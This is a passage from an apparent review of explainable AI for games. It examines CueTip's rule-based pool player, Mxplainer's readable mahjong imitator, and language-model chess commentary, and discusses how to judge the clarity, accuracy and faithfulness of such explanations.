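Restricting a model to its rules is harder when the rules are written in words. In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model suggests rules for the current situation, the system selects one or more of them, and the language model chooses an action. But the prompt for this last step includes the situation as well as the rules. The language model could therefore base its choice on something unrelated to the selected rule, which CueTip's surrogate cannot do.

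### When a set of rules is enough

A bottleneck can harm play when it makes situations that call for different actions indistinguishable. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) gives an example with four positions in a loop, where an agent can move left, move right or stay. Positions 1 and 3 give a reward, and positions 2 and 4 do not. An agent whose only input is whether its position number is even has all the information it needs and earns 9.5. If the only input is whether the number is divisible by 3, the agent cannot distinguish position 1, where it should stay, from positions 2 and 4, where it should move, and it earns 9.1.

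They measure the loss of information by comparing every pair of states with the same concept values. For each pair, they find the action whose expected future reward differs most between the two states. The largest difference over all pairs is ε. If V* is the reward that the best possible policy can expect from some state, and V_c is what the best policy limited to the concepts can expect, then

V* − V_c ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

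where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. If ε is zero, the concepts cost nothing, however much else they leave out. CueTip does not need to know the colour of the cloth, for instance.

The bound is too loose to estimate the drop in value in a real game. With γ at 0.9, the right-hand side is 200ε. If a win is worth 1 and a defeat 0, an ε of 0.01 allows a drop of up to 2, twice the value of a win. Raman and colleagues also define concepts as yes-or-no properties of a state, whereas CueTip's rule values are numbers that depend on the shot too. The principle still applies that a set of rules is adequate if shots with the same values have nearly the same chance of winning. Experiments are needed to measure how close CueTip comes to this.

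### How well the copies play

Memery and colleagues compared three versions of PoolMaster: the original program, its surrogate, and CueTip using that surrogate. When the surrogate plays alone, it starts from three random shots and adjusts them over 300 steps to raise the expected win rate. CueTip starts from shots based on the language model's suggestions, and in these games it was always asked to find the best shot.

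They also made the same three versions of a much weaker "greedy" agent. It aims each of its balls at the nearest pocket, sets everything except the direction at random, and picks the shot that pots the most balls. Each pair of agents played 100 games, with each agent going first in half. The table shows the percentage of games the agent in each row won against the agent in each column.

| | PoolMaster surrogate | PoolMaster | CueTip (PoolMaster) | Greedy surrogate | CueTip (greedy) | Greedy | Average |
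|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoolMaster surrogate | – | 62 | 73 | 81 | 77 | 86 | 75.8 |
| PoolMaster | 38 | – | 41 | 65 | 73 | 85 | 60.4 |
| CueTip (PoolMaster) | 27 | 59 | – | 45 | 64 | 77 | 54.4 |
| Greedy surrogate | 19 | 35 | 55 | – | 76 | 75 | 52.0 |
| CueTip (greedy) | 23 | 27 | 36 | 24 | – | 67 | 35.4 |
| Greedy | 14 | 15 | 23 | 25 | 33 | – | 22.0 |

(The paper gives the average for the greedy version of CueTip as 37.4%, but its individual results average 35.4%.)

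The PoolMaster surrogate beat every opponent, including PoolMaster, by 62 games to 38. CueTip also beat PoolMaster, by 59 to 41, but the evidence that it is the stronger player is weaker. If two players were equally strong, a given one would win at least 59 of 100 games about 4% of the time, and at least 62 about 1% of the time. Against the whole field, CueTip had a lower win rate than PoolMaster, 54.4% compared with 60.4%.

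Both surrogates could beat their agents because they learned from the results of the agents' play, and so could avoid shots that the agents overrated. Suppose that PoolMaster's own formula prefers shot A to shot B, but PoolMaster wins 60% of games after A and 70% after B. A program that has learned these win rates will play B. The greedy agent's surrogate beat the greedy agent by 75 to 25 for the same reason.

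The surrogate also plays differently from PoolMaster. PoolMaster potted one of its own balls on 82% of its shots and the surrogate on only 62%, yet the surrogate won more often. Memery and colleagues think this shows a better balance between attack and defence. Because the two play differently, the reasons for the surrogate's shots may not be the reasons for PoolMaster's. Memery and colleagues do not measure how often the two would choose the same shot. CueTip is therefore better evidence that a player can use expert rules to choose its shots than that such a player can explain another player's choices.

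CueTip lost to its own surrogate by 73 to 27. The main difference between them is the language model's contribution. Starting from the language model's suggestions led to weaker play than starting from random shots, and the strategy and difficulty labels may have drawn CueTip further from the shots with the highest expected win rates. CueTip potted a ball on 93% of its shots, the highest rate of all, so the suggestions probably favoured potting too heavily. Memery and colleagues call this a trade-off between performance and interactivity.

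### How much of good play the rules capture

These results show that the 29 rule values contain enough information to choose strong shots in 3Pool. The surrogate receives no other information about the table, but it beat a program designed for pool. This is better than one might expect from a textbook's advice to human players.

The rules alone do not explain the surrogate's results. The simulator computes each shot's outcome before the network judges the shot, and a rule function can use that outcome. A rule about potting balls is far more informative when its function can check whether a ball will drop. The surrogate can also adjust each shot hundreds of times. A human who learned the same 29 rules would have neither advantage. In addition, PoolMaster became known for playing eight-ball, the game used in the computer pool tournaments of its time, rather than 3Pool.

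The experiment also lacks two useful comparisons. A network trained the same way on the raw positions and shots would show how much information the rules lose. Networks trained on smaller sets of rules would show how many of the 29 matter, and perhaps five would do nearly as well. The surrogate's low potting rate does suggest it relies on more than the rule about potting balls, which Memery and colleagues wrote to apply "above all".

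Two further versions of CueTip left out the surrogate network. The language model proposed shots as before but also made the final choice. It won 26% of games on average without the expert rules and 32% with them, compared with 54.4% for the normal CueTip. Expert rules seem to be of limited use to a player unless it has learned how to weigh them against each other, as the surrogate did in training.

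The low figures are weaker evidence about language models in general, because Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that QUEEN's link between a language model and a chess network would also work in other games and in robotics, wherever a strong network already exists but cannot explain its decisions in words. A language model connected to a pool network in this way might choose shots much better than Llama did.

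### A readable copy of a mahjong player

The network inside CueTip is still opaque, even though its inputs have names. In *Mxplainer*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) made the whole decision readable. They wrote a simple mahjong player by hand, represented its preferences as adjustable numbers, and fitted those numbers so that it imitates another player.

In mahjong, four players take turns to draw and discard tiles. Each holds 13 tiles and needs a 14th to complete a winning hand, which is usually four sets and a pair. The competition rules define 80 scoring patterns, and a winning hand must score at least eight points from them. Much of the skill is in choosing which patterns to aim for.

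The hand-written player first searches for up to 64 winning hands that need the fewest additional tiles. It then gives each of these goals a value:

value = 100 × (the chances of getting each missing tile, multiplied together) × (the sum of the weights for the goal's scoring patterns)

The chance of getting a tile depends mainly on how many copies remain unseen. In an invented example, 100 tiles are unseen and a goal needs two of them. Two copies of the first tile remain, so the chance of drawing one is 0.02. The player already has the other two copies and could also claim a third from any of the three opponents, which adds 3 × 0.02, for a total of 0.08. Two copies of the second tile also remain, but the player can only draw it, so its chance is 0.02. If the pattern weights add up to 5, the goal's value is 100 × 0.08 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.8. The real program also adjusts some of these chances for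 the stage of the game and the number of neighbouring tiles still unseen.

For each tile it could discard, the program adds up the values of all the goals that do not need that tile and multiplies the total by the tile's weight. It then discards the tile with the highest result. The program has 126 adjustable numbers: 80 for scoring patterns, 34 for tiles and 12 for estimating the chances of getting a tile.

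Li and colleagues rewrote the calculation as a small neural network so they could fit its weights automatically to a record of another player's moves. They then copied the fitted weights back into the readable program. In a test using random weights, the network and the program gave identical outputs on 10,000 game states, so converting the trained network into the readable program loses nothing.

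One of their examples concerns the strongest mahjong program on Botzone, a website where game programs compete. It discarded the nine of bamboo, B9, at the start of a game, and nothing in its output showed why. The fitted copy considered 64 goals, including these four:

| Goal | Value | Tiles it does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Lesser Honours and Knitted Tiles | 1.000 | D7, C9, B6, B8, B9 |
| Knitted Straight | 0.125 | C9, B9, NW, RD, WD |
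| Pure Straight | 0.018 | D2, C3, C6, NW, RD, WD |
| Seven Pairs | 0.017 | B6, B8, B9, NW, RD, WD |

Three of these goals do not need B9, and their values add up to 1.142. The next-highest total is 1.125, for C9. B9 is only slightly ahead on these four goals, but it was far ahead over all 64. The copy's reason for discarding B9 is that it is useless for the most promising hands, which anyone can check by adding the values.

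### How closely the copy agrees

The final version of *Mxplainer* (2025) reports how often the target's actual move was among the copy's top three. The figure was 97.15% for a program that always tries to collect seven pairs, 93.47% for the Botzone program and 90.12% for a human player with about 34,000 recorded games. These figures exclude the more than 70% of game states that offered no real choice. Including them would raise the Botzone figure to about 98%.

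Agreement on the exact move was lower. In the earlier preprint, Li and colleagues found that the copy's first choice matched the Botzone program's in 71.95% of cases, compared with 75.31% for a neural network with 34 million parameters and 28.91% for a collection of 100 decision trees. Perfect agreement is not a realistic aim, because several discards are often equally good in mahjong and a player may make them in an arbitrary order. The comparison with the neural network is more informative, and it suggests that a readable player with 126 numbers can imitate the program almost as well as a much larger model. Still, the copy would have made a different move more than a quarter of the time, and its calculation cannot fully explain the program's choice in those cases.

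The fitted weights mostly make sense. For the program that collects seven pairs, the weight for that pattern was 56 out of a total of 100, and the next highest was 7. The weights also control the choices, at least in the copy. When Li and colleagues multiplied one pattern's weight by ten in the copy of the Botzone program, that pattern's share of winning hands rose from 2.59% to 5.76%, while no other major pattern's share changed by more than one percentage point.

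It is less safe to read the fitted weights as the target's preferences. The Botzone program won with a "fully concealed hand" more often than the human did, but its fitted weight for that pattern was lower. Each weight combines how much a player likes a pattern with how hard the pattern is to complete, so comparing the weights of two patterns for the same player is not meaningful. The fitted program also assumes that opponents discard at random, although good players hold back useful tiles. *Mxplainer* acknowledges that the weights probably absorb some of the resulting error. A high weight might therefore correct for that error rather than reflect a preference.

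The hand-written player picks goals and works towards them, but it also cannot represent some strategies, such as long-term deception. If the target discards a tile to mislead an opponent, the copy can only explain the discard in terms of its own hand. Adding more adjustable numbers improved agreement slightly but made the player harder to understand. In the preprint's top-three test, agreement rose from 92.75% to 94.57% with 3,280 adjustable numbers.

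CueTip's experts supply separate rules, and a network learns how to combine them. In Mxplainer, people also write the method of combination, and training only adjusts the preferences. A reader can therefore follow a mahjong decision from the goals to the discard, while in CueTip the step from rule values to expected win rate stays hidden. But CueTip explains its decisions in a few sentences of plain English, whereas Mxplainer gives a table of goals, values and tiles, and readers need to know the scoring patterns to understand it.

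## What makes a rule-based explanation good

CueTip's few sentences are easier to read than Mxplainer's table, but which explanation is better depends on what the player wants. A beginner may want clear advice that improves their play. Any player needs the advice to be true of their current position. Someone deciding whether to trust the program also needs the explanation to be faithful to the program's choice. "Explanation quality" can mean any of these, and an explanation can be good in one respect and bad in another. For example, a comment about an open path to the pocket can be clear and persuasive but useless because a ball is in the way.

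Bhaskar and colleagues set three criteria for chess explanations. The recommended move should be close to the best available, the explanation should support it by analysing alternatives, and the prose should be coherent, with few invented facts. They measured the first by playing strength and the second by whether the lines of play contained mistakes. These criteria are sensible for a chess coach, but a program could meet all three without giving its real reasons for a move.

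### Ratings and preferences

Memery and colleagues recruited 100 people online to rate CueTip's explanations of pool shots. Each participant watched animations of 20 shots and, after a compulsory ten-second wait, rated an explanation of each one from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent). Some explanations came from CueTip and the others from a baseline that used the same procedure and the texts of the expert rules, but not the rule values. Afterwards, participants reported how much experience of pool they had.

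| Experience of pool | CueTip | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.83 | 4.32 | 0.51 |
| Low | 5.22 | 4.61 | 0.61 |
| High | 5.24 | 4.13 | 1.11 |

Highly experienced players rated CueTip almost the same as players with a little experience, but they rated the baseline lower, so the gap between the two systems was wider for them. Memery and colleagues suggest that these players thought CueTip's explanations better reflected the actual shots. That is plausible, since an experienced player is more likely to notice a false remark about spin or position. But participants gave only an overall rating, so the study did not record which remarks they thought were false.

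Memery and colleagues report no significance test for these differences. The study collected 2,000 ratings, so a gap of half a point would be unlikely to arise by chance if the ratings were divided fairly evenly. The gap of 1.11 is less certain if only a few participants called themselves highly experienced, because 20 ratings from one person are not independent.

Both CueTip and the baseline had the rule texts, so the study measures only the benefit of adding rule values. Measuring the benefit of the expert rules themselves would require a comparison with explanations written without the rules or by a human coach.

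A rating also cannot show why somebody liked an explanation. A 6 might mean that the explanation was accurate, or only that it was well written. In one example from the study, the explanation was that the shot avoids a scratch and targets several balls, but has to get past some obstacles and leaves a poor position for later shots. Anyone can look for the obstacles in the animation, but judging the position for later shots takes some skill, and the animation doesn't show why a program would choose the shot.

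*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* describes a survey that asked 40 people for preferences instead of ratings. It covered two tasks, neither of them a game. An agent decided when to issue heat warnings in one and which patients should wear a limited number of monitoring devices in the other. About half of the participants judged each task, comparing an agent that selected a rule before acting with one that reasoned freely. Most preferred the rule-based agent's explanations in both tasks. However, they saw each agent's action along with its explanation, so some may have preferred an explanation because they agreed with the action.

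The survey also asked which explanations contained hallucinations, or made-up statements. For the patient-monitoring task, 42.4% of the human responses named the agent that reasoned freely, compared with 81.7% of a language model's responses. The language model's preferences between explanations still agreed strongly with people's, so agreement about which explanation is better does not guarantee agreement about whether it contains hallucinations.

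### When explanations help learners and when they harm them

For a learner, a better test is whether the explanations improve their play. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured this in a simple game. They defined the effect of explanations as

effect = accuracy after studying examples with explanations − accuracy after studying examples alone

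A negative result means that the explanations did harm.

Ai and colleagues first ran trials with noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the schoolchildren seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations exactly match the lines in noughts and crosses, but the game looks so different that players are less likely to use what they already know.

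A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. A player has a pair when they hold two territories of a winning combination and the third is still free. To win in two moves, the player should make two pairs, since the opponent can block only one, and leave the opponent with no pairs. To win in three moves, the player should first make a single pair that the opponent has to block, choosing it so that the two-move rule applies after the block.

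The main comparison involved 58 people, recruited online, whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. They answered 15 questions, studied nine examples and answered 15 more. Everyone learned which moves in the examples were right. Half also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on the program's rules.

The explanations had no clear effect on performance on one-move wins. On two-move wins, people who had seen explanations did better than those who had not (p = 0.028, meaning that a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time if explanations had no effect). On three-move wins, people who had seen explanations did worse (p = 0.005), although the two groups had started at the same level.

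The program's rule for three-move wins was correct, so a true explanation can still harm a learner. Ai and colleagues propose that explanations help only within a "cognitive window". A rule too complex to learn does harm, and a rule that takes as much effort to apply as working out the move directly brings no benefit. They measure complexity by the number of possible rules of the same size, because they assume people learn by searching among those rules. With their program's building blocks, a rule with n parts is one of 32ⁿ possibilities.

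The researchers used people's written descriptions of their strategies to estimate that the online participants could cope with rules with two parts (1,024 possibilities) and a group of university students with four (about a million). The three-move rule has seven parts, or about 34 billion possibilities. These estimates came from the same experiments as the results they explain, so they are not an independent test of the theory. The student sample was also too small to confirm the results, with only nine people in the main comparison. But it seems likely that some participants learned part of the three-move rule and did worse with it than if they had worked out the moves themselves.

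Each of CueTip's expert rules is short, but the explanation in the paper's opening example combines five of them. Memery and colleagues did not test whether players improved after reading the explanations. They could test this with a similar experiment, in which players choose between two shots before and after studying explanations of other shots.

### Whether the explanation is true

Even a simple explanation will mislead a learner if it is false, so Memery and colleagues tested whether the language model could tell how far each expert rule applied to a shot. They sorted shots from the surrogate's training data into 25 groups with similar rule values and sampled evenly from the groups to cover many kinds of shot. They also converted each rule value into one of seven grades, from "very low" to "very high". The "moderate" grade runs from 0.375 to 0.625, and each of the others is half as wide.

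The language model then graded the same rules. Its error is the number of steps between its grade and the correct one. For example, if the correct grade is "moderate" and the model's is "low", the error is 2, because "moderately low" lies between them. The table shows the average errors for three sizes of Llama model.

| Model size | With rule values | Without rule values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 1.99 | 2.40 |
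| 8 billion parameters | 1.49 | 2.34 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.43 | 1.95 |

For the largest model, which CueTip uses, the difference was statistically significant for every rule except the one about the table's layout for defensive play.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems that rule values keep the explanations accurate, because the prompt in the first condition contained the answers. It listed every rule value as a percentage, along with a table for converting percentages into grades. A model given 80% only had to look up that 75% to 87.5% means "high", which a few lines of ordinary code would do without errors. The largest model's average error of 0.43 means that it got up to 43% of the grades wrong, since each wrong grade is at least one step out. The smaller models were more than one step out on average, even with the answers in their prompts.

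The control prompt had neither the rule values nor the conversion table, so the model had to estimate both how hard a cut angle was and where the boundary lay between "moderately high" and "high". Some of the error of 1.95 may come from using the grades differently rather than from misjudging the shot. A fairer control would have included the table and left out only the values.

If the correct grades were spread evenly over the seven steps, random guessing would give an average error of 2.29, and always answering "moderate" would give 1.71. The largest model's error of 1.95 is between the two. The real grades are probably not spread evenly, since many rules barely apply to a typical shot. Still, the model does not seem to have learned much about the rules' relevance from the ball positions and the list of events. This supports the decision to calculate rule values in code, at least with a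 language model from 2024, provided that the code is right.

The test did not check CueTip's finished explanations. CueTip's prompt already describes in words how far each rule applies to a shot, so the language model does not have to convert percentages. The model could still make mistakes when it turns those grades into sentences. For example, it might be given a grade of "low" for sidespin and still warn the player to be careful with spin, because pool advice often includes such warnings. To measure how often this happens, somebody would have to check the explanations claim by claim.

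### Fluent and correct chess comments

In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) asked five strong chess players to judge the truth of explanations separately from their style. Each player assessed 250 comments, five from different sources for each of 50 moves. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Completeness | Fluency |
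|---|---|---|---|
| People on a chess forum | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o with a chess engine's evaluation | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o with the evaluation and chess concepts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

On its own, GPT-4o wrote much more fluently than the people on the forum, but its comments were far less correct. Adding an engine's evaluation helped a little, and adding concepts such as king safety brought correctness close to the human level. The fifth source was an older neural network trained on forum comments. Its comments averaged only nine words, which left few chances for error, and they scored 0.63 for correctness but only 0.15 for completeness.

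Kim and colleagues took the concepts from an early version of Stockfish, whose hand-written evaluation terms work much like rule functions. They used this version to score 200,000 positions for each concept, and treated the highest and lowest 5% as clear examples of the concept's presence and absence. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using the internal activity of Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess engine. To explain a move, they measured each concept before and after the move and told GPT-4o to focus on the concepts that had changed most.

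The improvement was mostly in concrete facts. The share of comments that mentioned illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 46% for GPT-4o alone to 20% with the evaluation and concepts. Misunderstandings of immediate advantages fell from 46% to 26%. But misunderstandings of long-term advantages stayed at 28%, and wrong overall assessments rose from 32% to 34%. Naming the relevant concept did not ensure that the comment reflected its importance.

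The players agreed much more about correctness than about relevance, completeness, clarity or fluency. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.54 for correctness and between 0.18 and 0.24 for the other four. If the same is true in pool, asking experienced players to mark false statements would give more reliable results than CueTip's single rating of quality.

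An accurate explanation is still not good if its facts are trivial. Press and Golubev tested eight language models on chess and Go and found that the models' explanations often relied on superficial observations instead of ideas that apply more widely.

### Whether the explanation gives the real reasons

Faithfulness is harder to judge, because a reader cannot check it by looking at the pool table. CueTip's language model cannot identify which rules mattered most, because its prompt includes how far each rule applies but not how much it influenced the choice. The prompt also omits the predicted win rate, the player's request and the shots that CueTip rejected. If CueTip rejected a shot with a better chance of winning because the player had asked for a defensive one, the language model would have to explain the choice without the main reason for it.

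CueTip is prompted for the pros and cons of a shot, not for its reason for choosing it. The shots in the user study came from the surrogate's training data, so PoolMaster or the greedy agent had chosen them, not CueTip. CueTip's explanations are therefore more like a coach's comments on somebody else's shot than an account of a decision. That may be enough for a learner, but it is less useful to a player deciding whether to trust the program's judgement over their own, or to a programmer looking for the cause of a bad shot.

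Using one language model for both the decision and the explanation does not solve the problem. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, studied language models' explanations of their own moves in 200 endgame puzzles. The chosen move was easy to work out from an explanation, but much harder once Parfenova removed explicit hints about it, so much of the apparent link between explanation and decision came from restating the decision. The text could still influence the model, since plausible explanations taken from other puzzles made it less likely to choose the correct move. Parfenova concluded that the explanations gave only limited evidence of faithful reasoning.

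*Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* prompts the language model to explain why it chose "the optimal action", which invites a justification whether or not the action was good. During training, a language model also answered three questions about each rule. It always answered yes when asked whether the rule fitted the action, so this question could not separate good rules from bad ones. Asking whether the rule alone was enough to work out the best action was more informative, and scores fell when training no longer rewarded rules for passing the three checks.

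### Information that a program has but may not use

When an agent is a neural network, researchers often look for human concepts inside it by probing, which means training a separate, usually simple model to predict a concept from the network's internal activity. The concept might be whether one side has an extra queen. If the predictions are accurate, the network must contain information about the concept. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) describes how earlier researchers used probes to show that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, represented the value of the pieces early in training and subtler ideas later.

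A network may not use every concept that a probe can find in it. Pálsson tested this for six concepts in Stockfish's neural network. For each concept, he trained a version of the network without any positions where the concept applied, then had it play 9,000 games against one trained on all positions. The loss in playing strength shows how important the concept is. It was 31.6 Elo points for having a queen when the opponent has none, 21.7 for having the only pair of bishops and 10.0 for having the only pair of knights. For a concept chosen to be useless, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, the loss was 1.8, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

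Probing accuracy correlated only moderately with importance, at 0.68 to 0.73 depending on the type of probe (1 is a perfect correlation). Probes detected the pair of bishops and the pair of knights almost equally well, although losing the pair of bishops did about twice as much damage. The drop in a probe's accuracy when the concept was missing from the training data correlated more strongly with importance, at 0.83 to 0.92. All of these figures are imprecise because they are based on six concepts.

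A probe can also miss information that is there. Pálsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. During training, the network became better at preserving whether White had a queen, but the simplest probe became worse at detecting this in the compressed numbers. A more complex probe correctly tracked the improvement.

Kim and colleagues' commentary system relies on concepts of this kind. It selects the ones that change most after a move, which may not be the ones that affect Leela's evaluation of the move. CueTip does not need probes, because its rule values are the network's inputs. But a high rule value, like an accurate probe, shows that information is available to the network, not that the network uses it.

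### Finding the reasons that mattered

The simplest remedy is to change one rule value, run the surrogate again and measure how much the prediction changes. For example, a shot might leave an easy insurance ball and also break up a cluster, with a value of 0.9 for both rules and a predicted win rate of 0.70. Lowering the insurance-ball value to 0.4 might only reduce the prediction to 0.69, while lowering only the cluster value to 0.4 reduces it to 0.48. An explanation that praised the insurance ball would be true, but the high prediction depends on breaking up the cluster. CueTip could then give the language model each rule's effect on the predicted win rate along with its value. This would take little compute because the surrogate is a small network.

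Changing values one at a time can miss reasons that substitute for each other. Suppose a shot offers both a safe position and an insurance ball, and either is enough for a predicted win rate of 0.7. With neither, the prediction is 0.4. Removing only one of them leaves the prediction at 0.7, so neither would seem to matter.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this mistake. The method adds the reasons one by one in every possible order and averages the difference each makes. In this example, whichever reason comes first raises the prediction by 0.3 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.15. Together they account for the full rise from 0.4 to 0.7.

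Spinnato applied this method to chess pieces in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*. In one example, White has two rooks against Black's queen, and the engine gives each side a 50% chance. Without the queen, White's chance rises to 99.7%. Without one rook, it falls to about 28%. Averaged over all the orders, the queen lowers White's chance by 56 percentage points and each rook raises it by 28, so the three pieces cancel out.

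Twenty-nine rules have more than 500 million combinations, but a sample is enough for a good estimate. Spinnato used at most 10,000 altered positions for each board. CueTip's network could evaluate that many sets of rule values quickly.

Some of those sets would make no sense, however. If the value for a low risk of scratching drops from 0.9 to 0.1 while the value for a high risk stays at 0.1, the result describes a shot that is both likely and unlikely to scratch. The surrogate's training data contained nothing like this, so its prediction may be meaningless. Spinnato faced a similar problem in chess, where removing pieces can create illegal positions, and counted those he could not repair as draws. For CueTip, changing the values of related rules together or comparing the chosen shot with other physically possible shots would be safer.

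Explaining the predicted win rate also does not explain why CueTip chose a shot. Spinnato makes a similar distinction in chess between how much each piece contributes to an evaluation and why a player should prefer one move. CueTip chooses the shot with the highest total of expected win rate, strategy score and difficulty score. A faithful explanation would compare these totals for the chosen shot and the next best, much as QBKG compared two backgammon moves. It might then tell the player that another shot was more likely to win but did not fit their request for a defensive one.

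Methods for finding the important reasons need testing too. Pálsson compared several of them in Breakthrough, a board game in which two players race to get a piece to the far side. Each method ranked the pieces by their importance to a neural network's evaluation. He then removed the top-ranked piece and let the program continue playing. In roughly even positions, the player to move won 51% of games when no piece was removed. Removing the piece that Shapley values ranked highest reduced this to 38%. Removing the piece ranked highest by a method that measures the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input reduced it only to 49%, so losing that piece made little difference.

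A similar test would work for CueTip. After it explains a shot, an experimenter could set the rules cited in the explanation to typical values and have CueTip choose again from the same candidate shots. If the explanation is faithful, CueTip's choice should change more often than when the experimenter resets the same number of randomly chosen rules.

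## The work of turning an expert's rule into code

All of these tests rely on rule functions that somebody has already written. Memery and colleagues acknowledge that CueTip's explanations come "at the cost of" writing these functions, but they don't report how many hours or lines of code the 29 functions took.

Typing the code is probably the smallest part of the job. The programmer first has to decide what to measure, because a phrase such as "a difficult position" does not name a quantity, and then decide which measurements should count as 0 and which as 1. The function must also return a number for shots that have nothing to do with the rule. An expert should then compare the results with their own judgement of real positions. The programmer may have to start again after this comparison, as Berliner found when measuring backgammon blockades.

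CueTip also needs someone to label every rule as concerning either the value or the difficulty of a shot, and as offensive, defensive or neither.

### Which of CueTip's rules are hard to code

Memery and colleagues print the text of each rule but not the code for its function. The table sorts the rules by what a function would have to do to follow the text closely, though CueTip's own functions may be simpler.

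| What the code has to do | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Measure distances and angles on the table | 11, 14, 15, 16, 21, 24 | Distance, cut angle, balls in the way |
| Read the settings of the shot | 18, 20 | Sidespin, topspin and backspin |
| Go through the simulated events | 17, 28, 29 | Hitting a cushion first, several collisions |
| Repeat the shot with small errors | 12, 19, 22 | Risk of scratching, need for precise speed |
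| Combine other measurements | 23, 25, 26, 27 | Curved shots, "multiple effects" |
| Examine possible later shots | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 10 | Insurance balls, sequences of balls |
| Model the opponent | 5, 6, 7, 9 | Safety shots |
| Set a priority | 13 | Potting balls "above all" |

Ten of the 13 value rules require the program to look beyond the current shot, at what the player or the opponent could do next, but none of the 16 difficulty rules does. Explaining why a shot is hard therefore takes much less work than explaining why it is worth playing.

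When a rule combines existing measurements, the programmer still has to choose how to combine them. Under Rule 25, a shot is particularly hard when it involves several factors at once, such as cut angle, speed and sidespin. Suppose these have values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.37, although only one factor is high. The lowest value, 0.1, fits the rule better, but it would be 0 for a straight shot with extreme speed and heavy sidespin, which does combine two factors. The second-highest value works in both cases.

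Rule 13, to pot the most target balls "above all", is a different problem. A function can easily count the balls a shot pots, but "above all" means the rule should matter more than the other 28, which can't be measured from a shot. CueTip leaves it to the network to determine how much each rule matters, so the expert's priority has no guaranteed effect.

### A cheap rule and an expensive one

Rule 15 is that a shot gets harder as the cut angle grows. The cut angle is the angle between the cue ball's direction when it hits the object ball and the direction the object ball has to travel. The function uses the simulated events to find which ball fell into which pocket, works out the two directions and calculates the angle between them. If the cue ball travels straight up the table and the pocket is diagonally ahead of the object ball, the angle is about 45 degrees. A cut cannot exceed 90 degrees,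 so the simplest scale divides the angle by 90, which gives a rule value of about 0.5 for this shot.

However, difficulty does not rise evenly with the angle. A small error in aim changes the object ball's direction by an amount proportional to 1/cos(angle), which is twice as large for a 60-degree cut as for a straight shot, and nearly six times as large at 80 degrees. A programmer who knows this might use 1 − cos(angle) instead, which gives 0.29 for the 45-degree cut and lowers its grade from "moderate" to "moderately low" on the seven-step scale from CueTip's accuracy test.

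The function also needs a few exceptions. If the cue ball hits one ball into another, there are two cut angles. If the shot is purely defensive, there may be no pocket to measure from. Returning 0 in that case would be misleading, because in CueTip's prompt a low difficulty value means the shot is easy for the reason the rule describes. Even so, the code should be short.

Rule 3, on insurance balls, takes far more work. A function could proceed as follows:

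1. Simulate the shot to find where the balls come to rest.
2. Place an imaginary cue ball at each point of a grid, say 10 by 20.
3. From each point, test every target ball against all six pockets. A pot counts as easy if both paths are clear, the distance is short enough and the cut angle is small enough.
4. For each ball, calculate the share of grid points from which at least one easy pot exists, and return the highest share.

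If the best ball is easy to pot from 150 of the 200 points, the function returns 0.75. But the rule is for a ball that is easy to pot from "almost anywhere", so another programmer might require at least 80% of the table and return 0 instead. The programmer also has to judge what limits to set on distance and angle, which depend on how good the player is.

Running time also matters. With three target balls, the function tests 3,600 combinations of grid point, ball and pocket. If CueTip considers three candidate shots and adjusts each over 300 steps, it could compute the rule's value about 900 times to choose one shot, which requires more than three million tests. Simulating every pot at five speeds would be more accurate but would take more than 16 million simulations. Most programmers would settle for testing the geometry and ignore spin and speed.

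Safety shots are harder still, because the difficulty of a position depends on the opponent. When a ball blocks the direct path, a beginner may have no good reply, while an expert can bounce the cue ball off a cushion. One solution is to let PoolMaster play the opponent's reply and count how often it fails to pot a ball. But PoolMaster is slow. Memery and colleagues had it try five values each for speed, elevation and the two coordinates of the contact point, or 625 combinations. For rule 6, on shots that are both offensive and defensive, the code also has to alter the shot until the ball stays out of the pocket, then judge what the opponent could do after the miss.

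### Changing the rules later

Adding a 30th rule gives the surrogate a 30th input, so Memery and colleagues would have to retrain the network, but this need not take much computation. If the researchers have kept the original positions and shots, they can run the new function on all 2,500 of them and reuse the old win rates, which come from PoolMaster's games and do not depend on the rules. They trained the network in batches of 128 samples for 25 passes through the data, or only about 500 updates.

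Changing an existing function also requires retraining the network. If a programmer rescaled the distance function so that the same shot scored 0.85 instead of 0.38, the old network would treat an ordinary shot as a very long one.

Replacing PoolMaster with a stronger agent takes mostly computation, unlike changing the rules, which takes mostly human work. The rule functions can stay as they are, unless one of them uses PoolMaster to model the opponent. But the training data must come from the new agent, so all the games have to be simulated again.

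Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is an extreme case of hand-made knowledge that was hard to change, because its designers built the evaluation function into a chip. They aimed to include every evaluation term found in chess books and terms for the known weaknesses of computer players. The chip took more than three years to complete, while an earlier chip that only generated moves took about six months. The evaluation function accounts for only some of the extra time, because the new chip also controlled part of the search. The designers left connections for external hardware in case they discovered new weaknesses after the chip was finished.

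### Rules for simple chess endings

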